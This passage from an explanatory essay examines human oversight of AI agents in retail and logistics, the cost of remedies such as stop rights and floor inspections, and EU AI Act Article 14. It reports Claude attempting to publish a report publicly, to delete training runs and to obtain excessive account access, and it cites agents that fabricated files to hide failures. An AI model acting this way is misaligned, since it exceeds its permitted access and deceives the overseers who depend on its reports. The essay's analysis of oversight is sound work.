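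Answering an agent's questions takes store managers' time, so the agent needs some reason to ask. If it spends two minutes every morning asking each of 200 managers what has changed, it uses 400 minutes of their time, nearly seven hours a day. If it learns four useful facts, each has taken 100 minutes. An agent that asks only the managers of the 20 stores where yesterday's sales were unusual would use 40 minutes and might learn three of the four. It could miss that a shop across the road from one store closes tomorrow, because the closure hasn't affected sales yet.

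Agents may also observe some facts directly. With a camera at the dock, an agent might notice that a pallet is blocking the bay before any worker reports it. It could also record each correction, so that staff have to explain a leaking cap only once. People might report more because they could see that reporting works. Capable agents could remove most of the gap for ordinary facts that somebody can state or a camera can capture, and the predictions about hidden repairs and outdated records would matter much less. The gap would last longer for judgements that depend on what a group of people will accept, such as how dented a carton may be.

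Software can also check other software, as Anthropic's automated check does, so a company doesn't have to choose between trusting the agent and asking a tired person to approve everything. But if the checking software uses the same records as the agent, it is likely to approve the same delivery to a locked gate.

Agents can also misjudge what people want, a fault that the warehouse record barely covers. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which the automated check stopped Claude. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of computing work and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. When an employee asked for an account that could read billing data, it tried to get one with full control over everything.

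A colleague's local knowledge would probably have added little in the first and third cases. Claude presumably had enough information to tell that the website was public and that reading a bill doesn't require full control. It appears to have put completing the task ahead of limits that its users would have taken for granted. A store's ordering system can also have the wrong goal, as when it ignores the work of unpacking, but it can only order the wrong amount, while an agent with broad access can do things that nobody thought to forbid.

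An agent may also hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task made up files or used other sources without saying so. Workers on the floor may be in a good position to notice that a delivery never came. But limits on what the agent can do, such as spending caps and narrow access rights, protect more directly against misjudged goals than better information does.

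### What the remedies cost

Companies can try several remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Giving people on the spot the right to stop the agent costs little if stops are short. Suppose an hour's pause costs $400 in delayed orders and prevents $10,000 of damage when there is a fault. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than 4% of pauses are justified. A company that reprimands people for every unnecessary stop will get too few stops. A warehouse manager at Amazon got an enforcement test switched off within minutes, before explaining why. That arrangement was about right, whether or not the manager's complaint was correct.

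The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had the power to refuse the dangerous command, but 86% approved it. A right to stop should work better for faults that people can see, such as packages going round in circles, than for faults in a line of code. The agent also has to stop safely, because if it halts after cancelling one supplier and before ordering from the next, the factory will have no caps.

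Recording a short reason for each override also takes little time. At 15 seconds each, 100 overrides a month take 25 minutes. The experiment with forecasters mentioned earlier suggests that having to give reasons improves judgement. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Requiring a reason could therefore discourage good overrides as well as bad ones, especially on a busy day when something has gone wrong. It would be safer to let the override take effect at once, ask for the reason afterwards, and accept "looks wrong" as an answer.

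There is better evidence for inspecting the floor as well as the dashboard. In the grocery study described earlier, sales rose when staff counted the stock. An inspector could pick 50 of an agent's decisions at random each month, follow each one to the shelf or the dock, and ask staff what they had to change. If staff quietly repair 10% of the agent's decisions, the chance of finding no repairs among the 50 is only about 0.5%. At 20 minutes per decision, the inspection takes about 17 hours a month. It works only if staff can admit to a workaround without getting into trouble. A company that can adopt only one of these remedies should probably choose this one, because it also shows whether the others are working.

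Regular periods of manual operation cost more. In the earlier example, a store that ordered by hand one day in twenty lost 0.2% of its profit. The argument for doing this depends on how much skill matters. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People who know the work seem to oversee it better, and practice at overseeing doesn't seem to replace that knowledge. But participants rated their own skill, and the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

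Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular unaided work, but they did not test it in their paper. Doing the work by hand gets harder as an agent takes on more of it. A store manager can write one day's orders, but she can't take over an agent's conversations with 300 suppliers for an afternoon. Companies could instead have staff do parts of the work by hand in rotation, and the outages of 2025 suggest also rehearsing without the usual records.

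A company can test with little effort whether oversight works by planting a few false orders a month, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the overseer catches. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse to judge performance. The results would be most useful for deciding when the overseer needs a break, or when the company should stop counting that person's approval as a safeguard.

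### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider must build them into the system, specify what the organization using it should do, or both.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*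 page, organizations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act counts AI systems as high-risk if they have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as employment, or are part of products already subject to EU safety rules, which Annex I covers. Many of the decisions discussed so far fall outside both groups. An agent that only orders detergent or chooses boxes doesn't appear to be high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page also excludes parcel-tracking software and tips to couriers about busy areas, if couriers can ignore the tips without penalty.

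Its examples of high-risk systems include a scheduler at a retail or logistics company that assigns shifts partly by workers' punctuality and ratings. An agent that chose which applicants to hire, as Luna did in San Francisco, would very probably be high-risk too. A company can't avoid the classification just by adding a person who approves the results, according to draft Commission guidelines described in McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

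Whether the law covers staffing software depends on the kind of knowledge the software uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* gives the law's reasons for including systems that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. A program that applies one average rate to everyone may fall outside that category, but one that learns that Henry clears a backlog faster than Henrietta and assigns them accordingly probably falls inside it. A company that adds this sort of local knowledge to its software may therefore also have to let people oversee and override it.

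None of these duties under Article 14 applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on December 2, 2027, for high-risk systems under Annex III and on August 2, 2028, for those under Annex I.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). Article 14 doesn't say how many errors an overseer has to catch. Unless the standards or the courts settle that, a company might argue that a trained employee with a stop button is enough, even if that employee would approve six out of seven dangerous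 commands.
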